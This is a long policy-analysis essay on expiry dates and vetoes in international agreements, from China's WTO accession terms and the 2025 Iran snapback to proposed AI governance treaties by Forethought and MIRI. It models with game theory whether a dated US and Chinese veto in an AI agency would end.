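China has the better argument about purpose, since an expiry date that changed nothing would have been pointless. The other side can fairly reply that the drafters put a date on one subparagraph rather than the whole paragraph, as they did in section 16. The United States and the EU both kept most of what they wanted. The United States still classifies China as a non-market economy. The EU changed its law in December 2017 to a test of "significant distortions" that can apply to any country, which suggests that it doubted it could rely on the old rule. Nobody could have extended subparagraph (a)(ii) without China's agreement, but its users did not need an extension if they could find other legal grounds for doing much the same thing.

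### Iran and the sanctions that came back before the end date

Security Council resolution 2231 of 20 July 2015 endorsed the nuclear agreement between Iran, the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. The resolution ended earlier UN sanctions on Iran, subject to conditions, and replaced them with narrower restrictions. All its provisions were to end on 18 October 2025, and the Council would then stop treating Iran's nuclear programme as a separate subject.

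Until then, the other states in the agreement had a right called "snapback", which worked in this order:

1. One of them notifies the Council of what it believes to be significant non-performance of the agreement.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that continues the relief from sanctions.
3. If it adopts none, the old sanctions return.

This reversed the usual effect of the veto, since any permanent member could block the resolution needed to keep sanctions lifted. Russia and China had agreed to a procedure in which they could not use their vetoes to stop sanctions on Iran from returning.

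The resolution's earlier end dates took effect as written. In August 2020 the United States tried to extend the restrictions on Iran's trade in conventional arms, but only one other Council member voted for its draft. Russia and China voted against it, and eleven members abstained. Those restrictions ended that October, and the ones on missiles ended in October 2023. The United States also attempted a snapback in 2020, but most Council members said it had lost the right to do so when it left the nuclear agreement in 2018.

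Britain, France and Germany still had the right. They accused Iran of breaking the agreement's limits, including those on enriched uranium, and offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States and let inspectors back in. On 28 August 2025, 51 days before the deadline, they notified the Council. On 19 September a draft to continue the sanctions relief failed, with four votes for, nine against and two abstentions. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the resolution by six months failed by the same count. The old sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, Greenwich time, and the EU restored its own two days later.

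Under paragraph 12 of the resolution, a snapback also cancels the paragraph that contains the end date. The Europeans therefore hold that nothing expired on 18 October. Iran, Russia and China declared that day that the resolution had ended on schedule. They argue that the notification was invalid because the Europeans had broken their own commitments and had not completed the agreement's procedure for settling disputes.

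The text favours the Europeans on the main point, since only what the notifying state "believes" matters and the Council does not have to confirm it. The complaint about the dispute procedure is stronger, because the three governments started that procedure in January 2020 and never finished it. But no court is likely to decide the question. Sanctions work only if governments enforce them, and two permanent members say that these sanctions do not exist.

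The expiry date also affected when the Europeans acted, because a right that is about to expire gives its holders a reason to use it while they can. Snapback took 30 days, so they had to trigger it by about the middle of September or lose it. They might have waited longer if the right had been permanent. Iran had only to hold out for a few more weeks, which gave it a reason to refuse the terms of a postponement.

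### The six clauses compared

| Clause | What could end or change | If nobody acted | Whose agreement was needed | Did practice follow the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed review, Article 155 | The mining rules, after a review | The rules would continue | Three-quarters of the parties to change them | The 1994 agreement removed the clause before it ever applied |
| Shipping exemption, GATT 1994 | The exemption, but on no set date | It continues | The United States, to end it | Yes: reviews continue and so does the exemption |
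| IMF quota reviews | Members' shares of the votes | The shares stay the same | 85 percent of the votes, so the United States, to change them | Broadly: the reviews take place, but changes come late |
| Philippine bases | American base rights, from 16 September 1991 | No bases under the constitution, after a year's notice under the 1966 text | Both governments and 16 Philippine senators, to keep them | Yes, after fourteen more months |
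| China's accession terms | Special import limits in 2013, and a dumping rule in 2016 | Both would lapse | China, to extend either | Yes for the first, disputed for the second |
| Resolution 2231 on Iran | The resolution and the snapback right, on 18 October 2025 | Both would lapse | Nine Council votes and no veto to extend them, but one participant state to start a snapback | Disputed: Western governments say snapback came first |

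These six clauses are useful here because they differ so much from each other, but they are not a random sample, so the last column can't be used to calculate a success rate for reviews or end dates. Most of them are well known because somebody fought over them. Privileges that expired quietly, or that governments renewed without argument, are harder to find and could easily outnumber these.

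## Time limits in proposals for an international AI body, 2023 to 2026

No international agency yet has power over who may build advanced AI, so nobody has a veto in one. Governments have taken some steps towards cooperation, and research groups have drafted treaties that would go much further.

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to put AI under centralised control. In May 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested an American-led international body that would include China. American leadership would address part of the US objection, but OpenAI cannot commit any government to the idea.

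China's President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Five more, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). China was the first member to ratify it, and the organisation had 38 founding members by then (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). The United States has not joined.

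The new organisation's main tasks are to harmonise technical standards, help different systems work together and support open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states. A veto over such work would matter much less than a veto over who may train a powerful model. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the official announcement by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the organisation's purposes but not its voting rules or the agreement's duration, so it is unclear whether China, as founder and host, has any privilege there.

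UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI could not be governed by "a handful of countries", as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported. Two of the three drafts discussed below would give one or two countries that kind of control.

### Forethought's interim project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a plain-English draft treaty with a time limit. The treaty's members would jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The project's working name is "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite organisation.

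The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which Forethought considers essential to the supply of advanced chips. China could join later but would not be a founder, because Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse. Members would need the project's approval to train any AI using more than 10²⁷ computing operations.

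The treaty would be interim. Its parties would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of AGI being developed or in 2045, whichever came sooner.

An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived. The draft treaty does not specify who would appoint the committee. The appointment is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could presumably make it with its simple majority of the votes. The demanding definition of AGI also leaves room for dispute, since a system that could do nearly every job but not all of them might not start the five-year period. That dispute would not affect the 2045 date.

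Forethought presents its draft as unfinished work and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The gaps are still worth finding because several affect when American control would end.

### Why leave the final design until later?

Forethought explains the time limit in a companion note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). The argument starts from the possibility that the first project to build AGI would become a world government without anyone having planned it:

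1. The project must decide which principles its AI will follow. If its governing board has the last word on them, the board controls how the AI behaves, and how later systems behave too.
2. AI may then improve very quickly, partly by doing AI research itself.
3. If that improvement is fast, lasts long enough and stays inside the project, the project could become stronger than any government.

Voting rules written for a research project might then become rules for governing the world. Forethought argues that designing a good world government is very hard, and that people would do it much better later, after more thought and with help from advanced AI.

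The companion note also proposes fixed voting weights. After AGI, a country might be able to increase its population very quickly, for example with digital people, so "one person, one vote" would reward whichever country grew fastest. Forethought concedes that fixed weights could eventually become very disproportionate. A later renegotiation would give members a chance to correct them.

This is close to Koremenos's theory that limited terms let states learn before they renegotiate. It is a good argument for postponing the design, because nobody today knows much about governing a world with AGI, but it is much less reassuring about the distribution of power. In Forethought's scenario, a sufficiently dominant project could choose whether to give power back, and the United States would have most of the votes in that project. By the time the terms were renegotiated, the smaller members might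 be less able to insist on what they wanted, even though they would know more about what to ask for.

Forethought proposes some protection against an American takeover of the project. Half the computing capacity would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The founders would also hold separate parts of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them. Any four founders could therefore block decryption. The draft treaty includes only one of these safeguards, the division of computing capacity.

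### How the votes add up

Votes in the project would be proportional to ownership shares. The United States would have 52 percent, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent, an average of just under 2 percent each. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that have respected the training limit and have not attacked members. Half of that 10 percent would be divided equally among these countries and the other half in proportion to population. Later members, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages.

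Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include which company builds the AI, what limits apply to its principles, when to deploy a model, whether to exclude a country that wants to join, and whether to amend the treaty.

If all the equity carries votes, the United States has a veto over every decision, because the other holders together have only 48 percent. To pass an amendment, it needs another 14.67 points. The other founders have 15, which brings the founding group to 67 percent, a third of a point above the threshold. The remaining holders have 33 percent, a third of a point too little to block an amendment. China could not block one even if it bought all 23 points available to later members and had the support of every country with reserved equity.

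This also affects the deadline, because the United States and the other founders could agree to amend the 2045 date or delete it, even if every later member objected. China's terms of entry to the World Trade Organization protected it better, because the other members needed its consent to extend the dated rules against it.

These sums change once companies buy in, because companies would own equity without having votes. The draft treaty requires a two-thirds "vote share" for major decisions, which suggests that equity without votes drops out of the count. Unsold equity presumably drops out too. The reserved 10 percent may also carry no votes while non-members hold it, since Forethought lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership. The shares would then be:

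| Equity that carries votes | Total points | United States | United States and other founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| All except the reserved 10 points | 90 | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| All except the 23 points for later buyers | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| The founders' equity only | 67 | 77.6% | 100% |

In the last two cases the United States has more than two-thirds of the votes and could amend the treaty by itself. It has at least two-thirds whenever 22 or more of the 100 points carry no votes. That would be true at the start, before anyone had bought the 23 points, and would remain true if companies bought nearly all of them.

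If "two-thirds" instead means two-thirds of all equity, including equity without votes, an amendment would need 66.67 of the founders' 67 points when only the founders can vote. Even New Zealand could block it if it held more than a third of a point. The treaty would need one more sentence to specify which count applies.

Forethought's summary of the proposal also requires at least two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions. That means six of the nine, so any four, such as the four chip-supplying countries, could block a decision however many votes the United States had. The draft treaty omits this requirement. The omission is probably an oversight, because Forethought says elsewhere in the note that American power would face "meaningful constraints" on the most important decisions. Under some of the counts above, the founders' agreement would be the only constraint left.

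### What if 2045 passes without an agreement?

The draft treaty would require the parties to make definitive arrangements by the deadline, but it does not specify what happens if they fail.

On the most natural reading, the interim rules would continue, since the text sets no separate expiry date for them. Intelsat's interim agreement expressly provided for this. The United States would then keep its veto and its majority for as long as the talks lasted. On another reading, "interim" means the whole treaty lapses at the deadline. That would release every member from the limit on training runs and leave unsettled who controlled the AI the project had already built, which is a frightening default for everybody.

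The draft also does not explain how the parties would adopt the definitive arrangements. If these count as an amendment, a two-thirds majority of votes that includes the United States could adopt them and bind the other parties. If they count as a new treaty, each government could decide for itself whether to sign. In the companion note, Forethought calls for a binding agreement to renegotiate after a certain number of years, but governments can honour such a commitment without ever reaching a new agreement.

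### MIRI's agreement: two vetoes and no end date

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Forethought's limit, and monitor those above 10²². It would also track AI chips and restrict some research.

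An Executive Council would govern the coalition. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it would act only by consensus, so each would have a veto. Each could also veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council on the grounds that it reflects where power over AI lies and keeps the agreement easy to change. They describe it as modelled on the NPT's Board of Governors, by which they must mean the IAEA's, but it only slightly resembles that board, which has 35 members and no vetoes.

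The consensus rule would also apply to enforcement. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site would need the Council's approval, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both governments verify compliance independently with their own intelligence services. If a party found credible evidence of a dangerous project, it could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, a military strike. The Council would then review whether the response had been justified, but a finding against the United States or China would need that country's consent.

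Scher and colleagues say that if amendments required consensus, short-term pressure could not easily weaken the rules. The requirement would also make the rules hard to tighten, which may become necessary. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. The restrictions on research are meant to stop this, but if it continued at the same rate, a training run at the legal limit three years later would match the ability of a run that used 27 times as much computing at the start.

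In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower the limits at once, but the change would last only thirty days unless the Council approved it. This sunset clause favours the two countries that hold vetoes, because either could end an emergency restriction by withholding its approval until the thirty days ran out.

### What other countries could change

Amendments would take effect as soon as the Council agreed on them. Other parties could make recommendations, which the Council would have to consider but would not have to follow. Those parties would not vote on amendments or ratify them.

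Under the MIRI agreement, two governments could rewrite the obligations of all the others. This goes further than the privilege of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, who can block amendments to the UN Charter but cannot impose them.

The Council would hold a review conference every three years and invite every party. Scher and colleagues took the wording from the NPT's review clause. The conference would assess how the agreement was working but could not change it, so the two vetoes would continue even if the other parties opposed them.

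The two holders could admit other countries to the Council. Scher and colleagues expect that powerful states, or those with particular leverage over AI development, might get seats. Under a consensus rule, each new member would also have a veto, so enlargement would spread the privilege without weakening it for the existing holders. MIRI's *Summary* describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" American and Chinese.

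MIRI also frames the draft as a bilateral agreement that other countries would join later. The smaller states at San Francisco took part in writing the Charter and could ask for a review before they signed, but countries joining this agreement later would mostly receive a finished text. They would have few good alternatives to joining, because the agreement would deny advanced AI chips to countries outside it. The Netherlands is an exception, since the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that produce most AI chips. But a country with that much leverage might well ask for a seat and a veto of its own instead of an end date for the other two countries' vetoes.

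### Unlimited duration and a costly exit

The agreement would have unlimited duration. Scher and colleagues intend it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They suggest some conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as years of proven success in making AI systems do what their developers intend, but the article on duration does not end the agreement automatically when those conditions are met. The Council would have to agree to end the restrictions, so either veto holder could prolong them.

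There are good reasons not to set an end date for the restrictions on AI. Nobody knows how long the safety research will take, and Scher and colleagues warn that a pause of, say, five years might not be enough. A fixed end would also give every developer a date to prepare for. These reasons don't apply to the voting rule, which could change while the restrictions continue, much as the Montreux convention remained in force after the foreign courts in Egypt closed.

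Under the MIRI agreement, a party could withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The NPT has the same test but requires only three months' notice. A state that left the MIRI agreement would also have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, under the supervision of the technical body and Council members. It could still face sanctions or attack afterwards if it worked towards superintelligence.

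These terms make sense for stopping a race, since a state that could leave with its chips could start training at once. They also remove most of the pressure that other states might put on the holders by threatening to leave. Under these terms, the United States and China would have the most to surrender if they left, but each would be strong enough to resist everyone except the other.

### A related draft without vetoes in the council

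MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote a 2025 book on the same danger, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its website has a different version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Many of the articles are nearly identical, but the voting rules differ.

This version has a council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have reserved seats, and the other ten are elected for two-year terms. Each member has one vote. Most decisions, including inspections, need a simple majority. Appointing or dismissing the head of the agency takes two-thirds, which is ten votes if all fifteen members take part. The ten elected members could supply those votes without the five. Ten is also the quorum, so the five could not block the council by staying away.

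The reserved seats are still a privilege, and they are permanent. The treaty has unlimited duration, and an amendment normally needs every party's acceptance. An amendment recommended by the council has a quicker route and takes effect unless a party rejects it within 90 days. A permanent member that wanted to keep its seat would then have to object openly and on time, which the UN Charter does not require. But any one party could block the amendment by objecting, so the quicker route would be unlikely to end the five reserved seats.

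### Where the dates are

| Draft | Who can block ordinary decisions alone | Who must agree to an amendment | What has an end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | The United States | Holders of two-thirds of the votes, so always the United States | The interim arrangement as a whole, with no default |
| MIRI | The United States and China, each | Every member of the Council, and nobody else | Only emergency changes to the limits |
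| Website of the book | Nobody | Every party | Only emergency changes to the limits |

None of the three drafts contains a veto with an end date. Forethought sets a deadline for replacing the whole arrangement but leaves open whether the American veto would survive if the parties missed it. MIRI gives the United States and China vetoes with no time limit. A fixed-term veto for both countries would therefore need a new clause that sets an end date for the veto itself and a voting rule to replace it.

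## Would a dated American and Chinese veto end on its date?

Suppose the United States, China and 28 other states create an agency to license the largest AI training runs and inspect data centres. For the first ten years, the United States and China can each veto any decision. After that, both vetoes lapse and a decision needs 20 of the 30 members' votes. No such agency exists, so the claims below about how its members would behave are inferred from other treaties and from bargaining theory. The votes and payoffs are invented.

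### Reasons to expect an end

If the vetoes lapse automatically in year ten, they end without the US Senate having to ratify a change or Beijing having to agree to one. A country that wants to keep its veto longer needs a new agreement with states that have little reason to grant it. Automatic expiry also ended the Mixed Courts in Egypt in 1949 and the special limits on Chinese imports in 2013.

The other members would also have leverage over the veto holders. Forethought lists threats that could push the United States to join the project Forethought proposes. Countries that make advanced chips, or the machines that produce them, could refuse to supply the United States or could supply China instead. Others could close their markets to American AI products, forbid their citizens to work on American projects, or build a joint programme of their own, an "Airbus for AGI". Forethought suggests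 that these threats might not have to be very credible, because its project would leave the United States in control of most decisions. Threats meant to end a veto would have to be very credible, because the holder would be losing its most valuable right. If only one holder resisted the lapse, chip suppliers could favour the other, but if both did, the suppliers would have no comparable customer to turn to.

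By year ten, a veto holder might also prefer a smaller role. The United States gave up its Intelsat veto even though the rules would have let it keep the power. Comsat, the American company, managed the system for its first fifteen years, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, and then lost the job. The United States and China could likewise come to prefer a smaller role in an AI agency. If cheaper computing and better algorithms let many more countries train dangerous models, the two would come to depend on inspections in those countries, whose governments might cooperate more readily with an agency that treated every member alike.

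### Reasons to expect the vetoes to survive

An end date protects the other members only if the veto holders cannot move it. MIRI's draft lets Washington and Beijing amend the agreement by themselves, so they could delete the date whenever they both wanted to. A better amendment rule would prevent that, but they could still veto everything else for ten years. By blocking the budget, the hiring of inspectors or the rules of procedure, they could leave the agency too weak to enforce a decision against them when the veto expired.

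A treaty can also contain a veto in more than one place. The draft that MIRI summarises requires both American and Chinese inspectors on site to approve the larger training runs that it still permits. If a clause ended only the vetoes in the governing council, either country's inspectors could still stop any of these runs, so the clause would have to cover every veto in the treaty.

The holders could also threaten to leave. The European Community's treaty ended France's veto on schedule, but France recovered most of it in 1966 by staying away from meetings. The United States and China would be much harder to do without in an AI agency than France was in the Community.

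AI itself could make this threat more powerful. In Forethought's most extreme scenario, the first project to build superintelligence might automate more than 99 percent of the economy and disarm every other military power without bloodshed. A refusal to sell it chip-making machines would then hardly matter. But even far short of this, a veto holder would gain from waiting if it needed the other members less in year ten than when it signed.

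### A promise that is credible only at first

Political scientists who study war have explained why such promises fail. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argues that because war destroys lives and property, some settlement nearly always exists that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason they may not reach it is that a state that is growing stronger cannot commit itself to forgo the better terms it will later be able to demand. This problem can arise without deceit or greed. In Fearon's model, the states understand each other's motives perfectly, but the rising state still has reason to ask for more once it can get it.

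Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism lies behind several kinds of conflict. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is large and fast compared with what the parties save by avoiding a fight. Powell notes that bargainers may be unable to commit themselves because, for example, one Congress cannot bind another. If the ten-year veto began in January 2027, it would span three American presidential elections.

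The model also applies when a state threatens to leave an agency rather than to go to war. In a simple example, one state holds the veto and the other members act as a bloc. Cooperation produces 100 points of value a year, and a break-up destroys 20 of them.

| Situation | Holder, points per year | Others, points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Agency with the veto | 45 | 55 |
| Agency without the veto | 35 | 65 |
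| Break-up at signing | 30 | 50 |
| Break-up in year ten | 42 | 38 |

At signing, the holder would get 35 points a year by staying without a veto and 30 by leaving, so its promise to give up the veto looks sound. By year ten, AI has made it more self-sufficient, and it would get 42 by leaving, 7 more than by staying without the veto. The holder may have been sincere when it signed, but it now has a good reason to refuse to stay on those terms. The others would get only 38 if it left and 55 if they restored the veto, so they would rather restore it.

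Restoring the veto would take 10 points a year from the others, though, while the holder needs just over 7 to stay without it. If the others provide those points in another form, such as a larger share of the agency's computing power, they keep almost 58 points and the veto ends on time, even after a shift in power of this size.

A larger shift could prevent the treaty altogether. Suppose the others expect the holder to be able to get 60 points a year outside the treaty. It would then accept no less inside, so it could credibly promise them at most 40. But they can secure 50 a year for themselves by withholding chips at the start, which keeps the holder at 30. If the parties are patient, Powell's condition implies that the bargain fails when what the holder can get alone rises by more than a break-up destroys. Here the rise is 30 points and the loss is 20. In the table the rise was only 12,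 so the parties could still agree.

The speed of the shift matters because it limits how much the holder can give the others in advance. Suppose the others value each year 5 percent less than the one before. If they get 70 points a year for the first ten years and 40 a year after that, their weighted average is about 52, slightly more than the 50 they could secure by refusing. If the shift comes after only two years, they would average only about 46 even if they took all 100 points in both years and 40 a year after that, so they would do better to use their leverage at once.

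If the numbers were reversed, the holder could get 42 points alone at signing but only 30 in year ten. This would fit a country whose early lead is shrinking. In year ten it would rather stay in the agency for 35 points than leave for 30, so it could not credibly threaten to leave, and the veto would end.

The difficulty then comes at the signing. Ten years with a veto at 45 points a year, followed by 35 points a year without it, are worth about 39 a year on average to the holder. If its lead will fade whatever it does, staying out is worth about 35 a year, so it signs. But if it could use its lead to lock in 42 points a year permanently, for example by sabotaging rival projects, it would refuse unless the others gave it about 7.5 extra points in each of the first ten years. In Fearon's account of preventive war, a declining state similarly attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have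 to accept later, even if it does not expect to be attacked.

Forethought's scenario resembles the case of a rising holder, where an end date is least reliable. The reversed case may still apply to one of the two countries, since China could be catching up while the American lead shrinks, or the other way round.

### What a second holder changes

The United States and China may not want the same thing in year ten. Suppose that, of the 28 other members, ten usually vote with the United States, seven with China, and eleven with neither. Once the vetoes lapse, eleven votes are enough to stop a decision. The United States and its ten supporters would have exactly that many, but China and its seven would have only eight.

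The United States might therefore prefer that both vetoes end, because it could nearly replace the right it lost and China could not. China would want both to continue. If more of the members were friends of China, these preferences would be reversed. Each holder would care a great deal about who joined in the first ten years, and each could use its veto to keep the other's friends out, so the membership might hardly change for a decade.

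Each holder might instead be willing to lose its veto only if the other lost its own. If both vetoes expired on the same date, neither country would legally have to go first, but getting both to comply at the same time would be harder. A veto has ended in practice only when its former holder loses a vote it cares about and complies with the result. Iran, Russia and China dispute what expired under the Iran resolution in 2025. If China similarly declared that its veto was still valid, the United States would have to decide whether to obey a majority that its rival ignored, and each might wait for the other to obey first.

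The rivalry can also make the veto more likely to end on its date. In year ten, the holder could get 42 points outside the agency if its rival stayed under the agency's limits. If the rival would leave too, a race between them might cut that to 33. The holder would then be better off staying inside without a veto, at 35.

This protection fails if the first to leave gains a big enough lead. Powell gives a condition for first-strike advantages that applies here too. Let *d* be the fraction of the total value that a race would destroy. Let a holder's chance of winning be higher by *f* if it leaves first and lower by *f* if it leaves second. No division of the benefits keeps both holders in when

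2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If a race would destroy a fifth of the value, *d* is 0.2, and the condition holds when 2*f* is more than 0.25, meaning that leaving first instead of second would improve a holder's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Nobody can measure this advantage for AI today. It would depend on how quickly one side could resume training without the other noticing, so good monitoring would help. A known expiry date would make matters worse, because each holder would wonder whether the other meant to leave shortly before it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to the same rivalry and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before either side builds superintelligence.

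### Should the vetoes end at all?

The case for keeping both vetoes is serious. Without them, twenty members could order the United States to close a data centre or China to admit inspectors to a military site. The outvoted country might leave and resume training AI at full speed, and the agency could no longer restrain one of the two states that matter most. A race could also be dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite warnings that AI capable of undermining nuclear deterrence could give states a reason to strike first.

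Existing practice gives this argument some support. According to Forethought's survey of voting rules, organisations concerned with security are more likely than others to require unanimity, and unanimity tends to go with high compliance. The United States and China already both belong to ITER, a large project to develop fusion power, which requires unanimity for many decisions, including those on its budget, new members and amendments.

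But the evidence on compliance is weaker than it sounds. States can be expected to comply with decisions that each of them could have blocked, and the figures leave out everything that a veto prevented. Either veto holder could block an inspection of itself, even if the agency suspected it of cheating, so a race could begin without any state leaving the agency. The argument is also much stronger for some decisions than for others. A great power might well quit over inspectors at a missile laboratory, but would be unlikely to quit over the choice of a director. The argument therefore supports keeping a narrow protection after year ten more than keeping a veto over everything.

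### A ten-year term and a target in 2028

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It reached its previous goal, an automated "research intern", by September 2026. If the two vetoes began on 1 January 2027, March 2028 would come fourteen months into their term, with almost nine years left.

This is a company's aim for a system that would work under human supervision, not a forecast of when one country will no longer need the others. OpenAI also says it does not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself. But even if OpenAI met its target five years late, in March 2033, that would still be nearly four years before the vetoes ended. If automated research shifts power quickly, the shift will probably happen while the holders still have their vetoes, and year ten will be too late for the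 other members to use the leverage they had at signing.

A shorter term would help with this but cause other problems. A three-year term would end the vetoes in January 2030, when chip suppliers would probably still matter. But the holders would be less willing to sign, and they would face their first defeats when AI might be changing fastest and a race would be most tempting. The calculation above suggests a different remedy for a fast shift, giving the other members more of what they want at the beginning. Computing centres in their own countries and early access to the best models are worth more to them than a promise that the vetoes will end in 2037.

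### Dates, events and the problem of certifying AGI

The vetoes could instead end when AI reached a defined level of capability. OpenAI and Microsoft tried this in a contract. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the idea from 2019, when Microsoft's commercial rights covered only technology from before AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to press reports that Willison cites, a 2023 agreement instead defined it as the ability to earn early investors their maximum profits of about $100 billion.

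In October 2025 the two companies added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. It would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first.

The trigger lasted six more months. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced in April, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive and runs through 2032. Microsoft said the new agreement offered greater predictability. If two companies that already had a definition and a panel preferred fixed dates, thirty governments would probably find an event trigger even harder to use.

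In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcomed journalists to "the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, according to a press account quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). The remark was easier to make because no money depended on it any more. Under the terms of October 2025, a formal declaration would have put the question to the panel and could have ended the revenue share. A government whose veto depended on the term would be at least as careful about using it as OpenAI had reason to be under those terms.

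Experts without a stake might disagree too. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither he nor Brockman gave a definition or a test. The model they had in mind, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well an AI handles unfamiliar interactive environments. It scored 99.9 percent when the test's standard software was replaced with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. A panel could defend either verdict on whether the model was AGI, depending on which set-up it chose.

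A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), counts four incompatible definitions of AGI and notes that China took no part in setting them. It also reports that the time Astra could work alone fell from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rose from 50 to 80 percent. The commentary takes the continuing disagreement as evidence that AGI has not arrived. That test would be useless in a treaty, because a veto holder could prevent AGI from ever "arriving" by continuing to disagree.

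Whether the vetoes ended would therefore depend largely on who certified AGI. If both holders had to agree that AGI existed, either could keep the vetoes in force by refusing. If a majority of members decided, they could declare AGI prematurely to end the vetoes. An independent panel would be better than either, but a holder with a veto over appointments could leave its seats empty. The panel would also need access to the most capable systems, which a government could keep secret. Under the 2025 contract, the experts had a role only after OpenAI had declared AGI.

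Even a perfect panel might act too late, because AGI could arrive just when a veto holder had become strong enough to ignore the panel's finding. An earlier event, such as AI doing a set share of AI research, would leave the other members with more leverage, but it would be hard to measure. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Yet more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. A count of workdays would therefore show AI doing most of the work while it still depended heavily on people.

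A calendar date may well fall at the wrong moment, but nobody can dispute whether it has come. The safest way to use an event is to set a fixed end date and let the event only bring it forward, as the 2025 contract did for research methods. A dispute over certification could then delay the end of the vetoes only until the fixed date.

### How five remedies would work

If the treaty included an automatic expiry clause, the vetoes would probably end in law on their date. The greater danger is that the United States or China would then leave the agency or ignore majority decisions. A remedy therefore has to make staying and complying attractive, as well as close gaps in the text.

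If only the vetoes lapsed automatically, the licences and inspections would stay in force, so members could end the privilege without risking the whole agency. Members could protect the expiry date by requiring all thirty to agree to any change. This would stop the two holders from extending their own rights, but it would also let any one member block a compromise with a holder that was about to leave.

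*Renewal only by states without a veto* would stop the holders from voting on their own vetoes, but not from lobbying. In the example, a simple majority of the 28 other members is 15. The ten friends of the United States and the seven friends of China have 17 votes together, so the two holders could arrange to renew both vetoes without any independent votes. A two-thirds rule would require 19 votes, including at least two from independent members, and a three-quarters rule would require 21, including at least four. A secret ballot would make promises to the holders harder to enforce. But in 1995 the United States pressed individual governments hard to support a permanent NPT in case the conference held a ballot, which it never did. A great power might work as hard for a few votes here, and a threshold high enough to defeat such pressure might deter the holders from signing.

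*A share that shrinks by stages* needs weighted votes. Suppose each holder starts with 40 percent and loses two percentage points a year to the other members, while decisions need two-thirds of the votes:

| Year | Each holder's share | Can one holder block alone? | Can the two decide alone together? | Can the two block together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 34% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
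| 4 | 32% | No | No | Yes |
| 10 | 20% | No | No | Yes |
| 12 | 16% | No | No | No |

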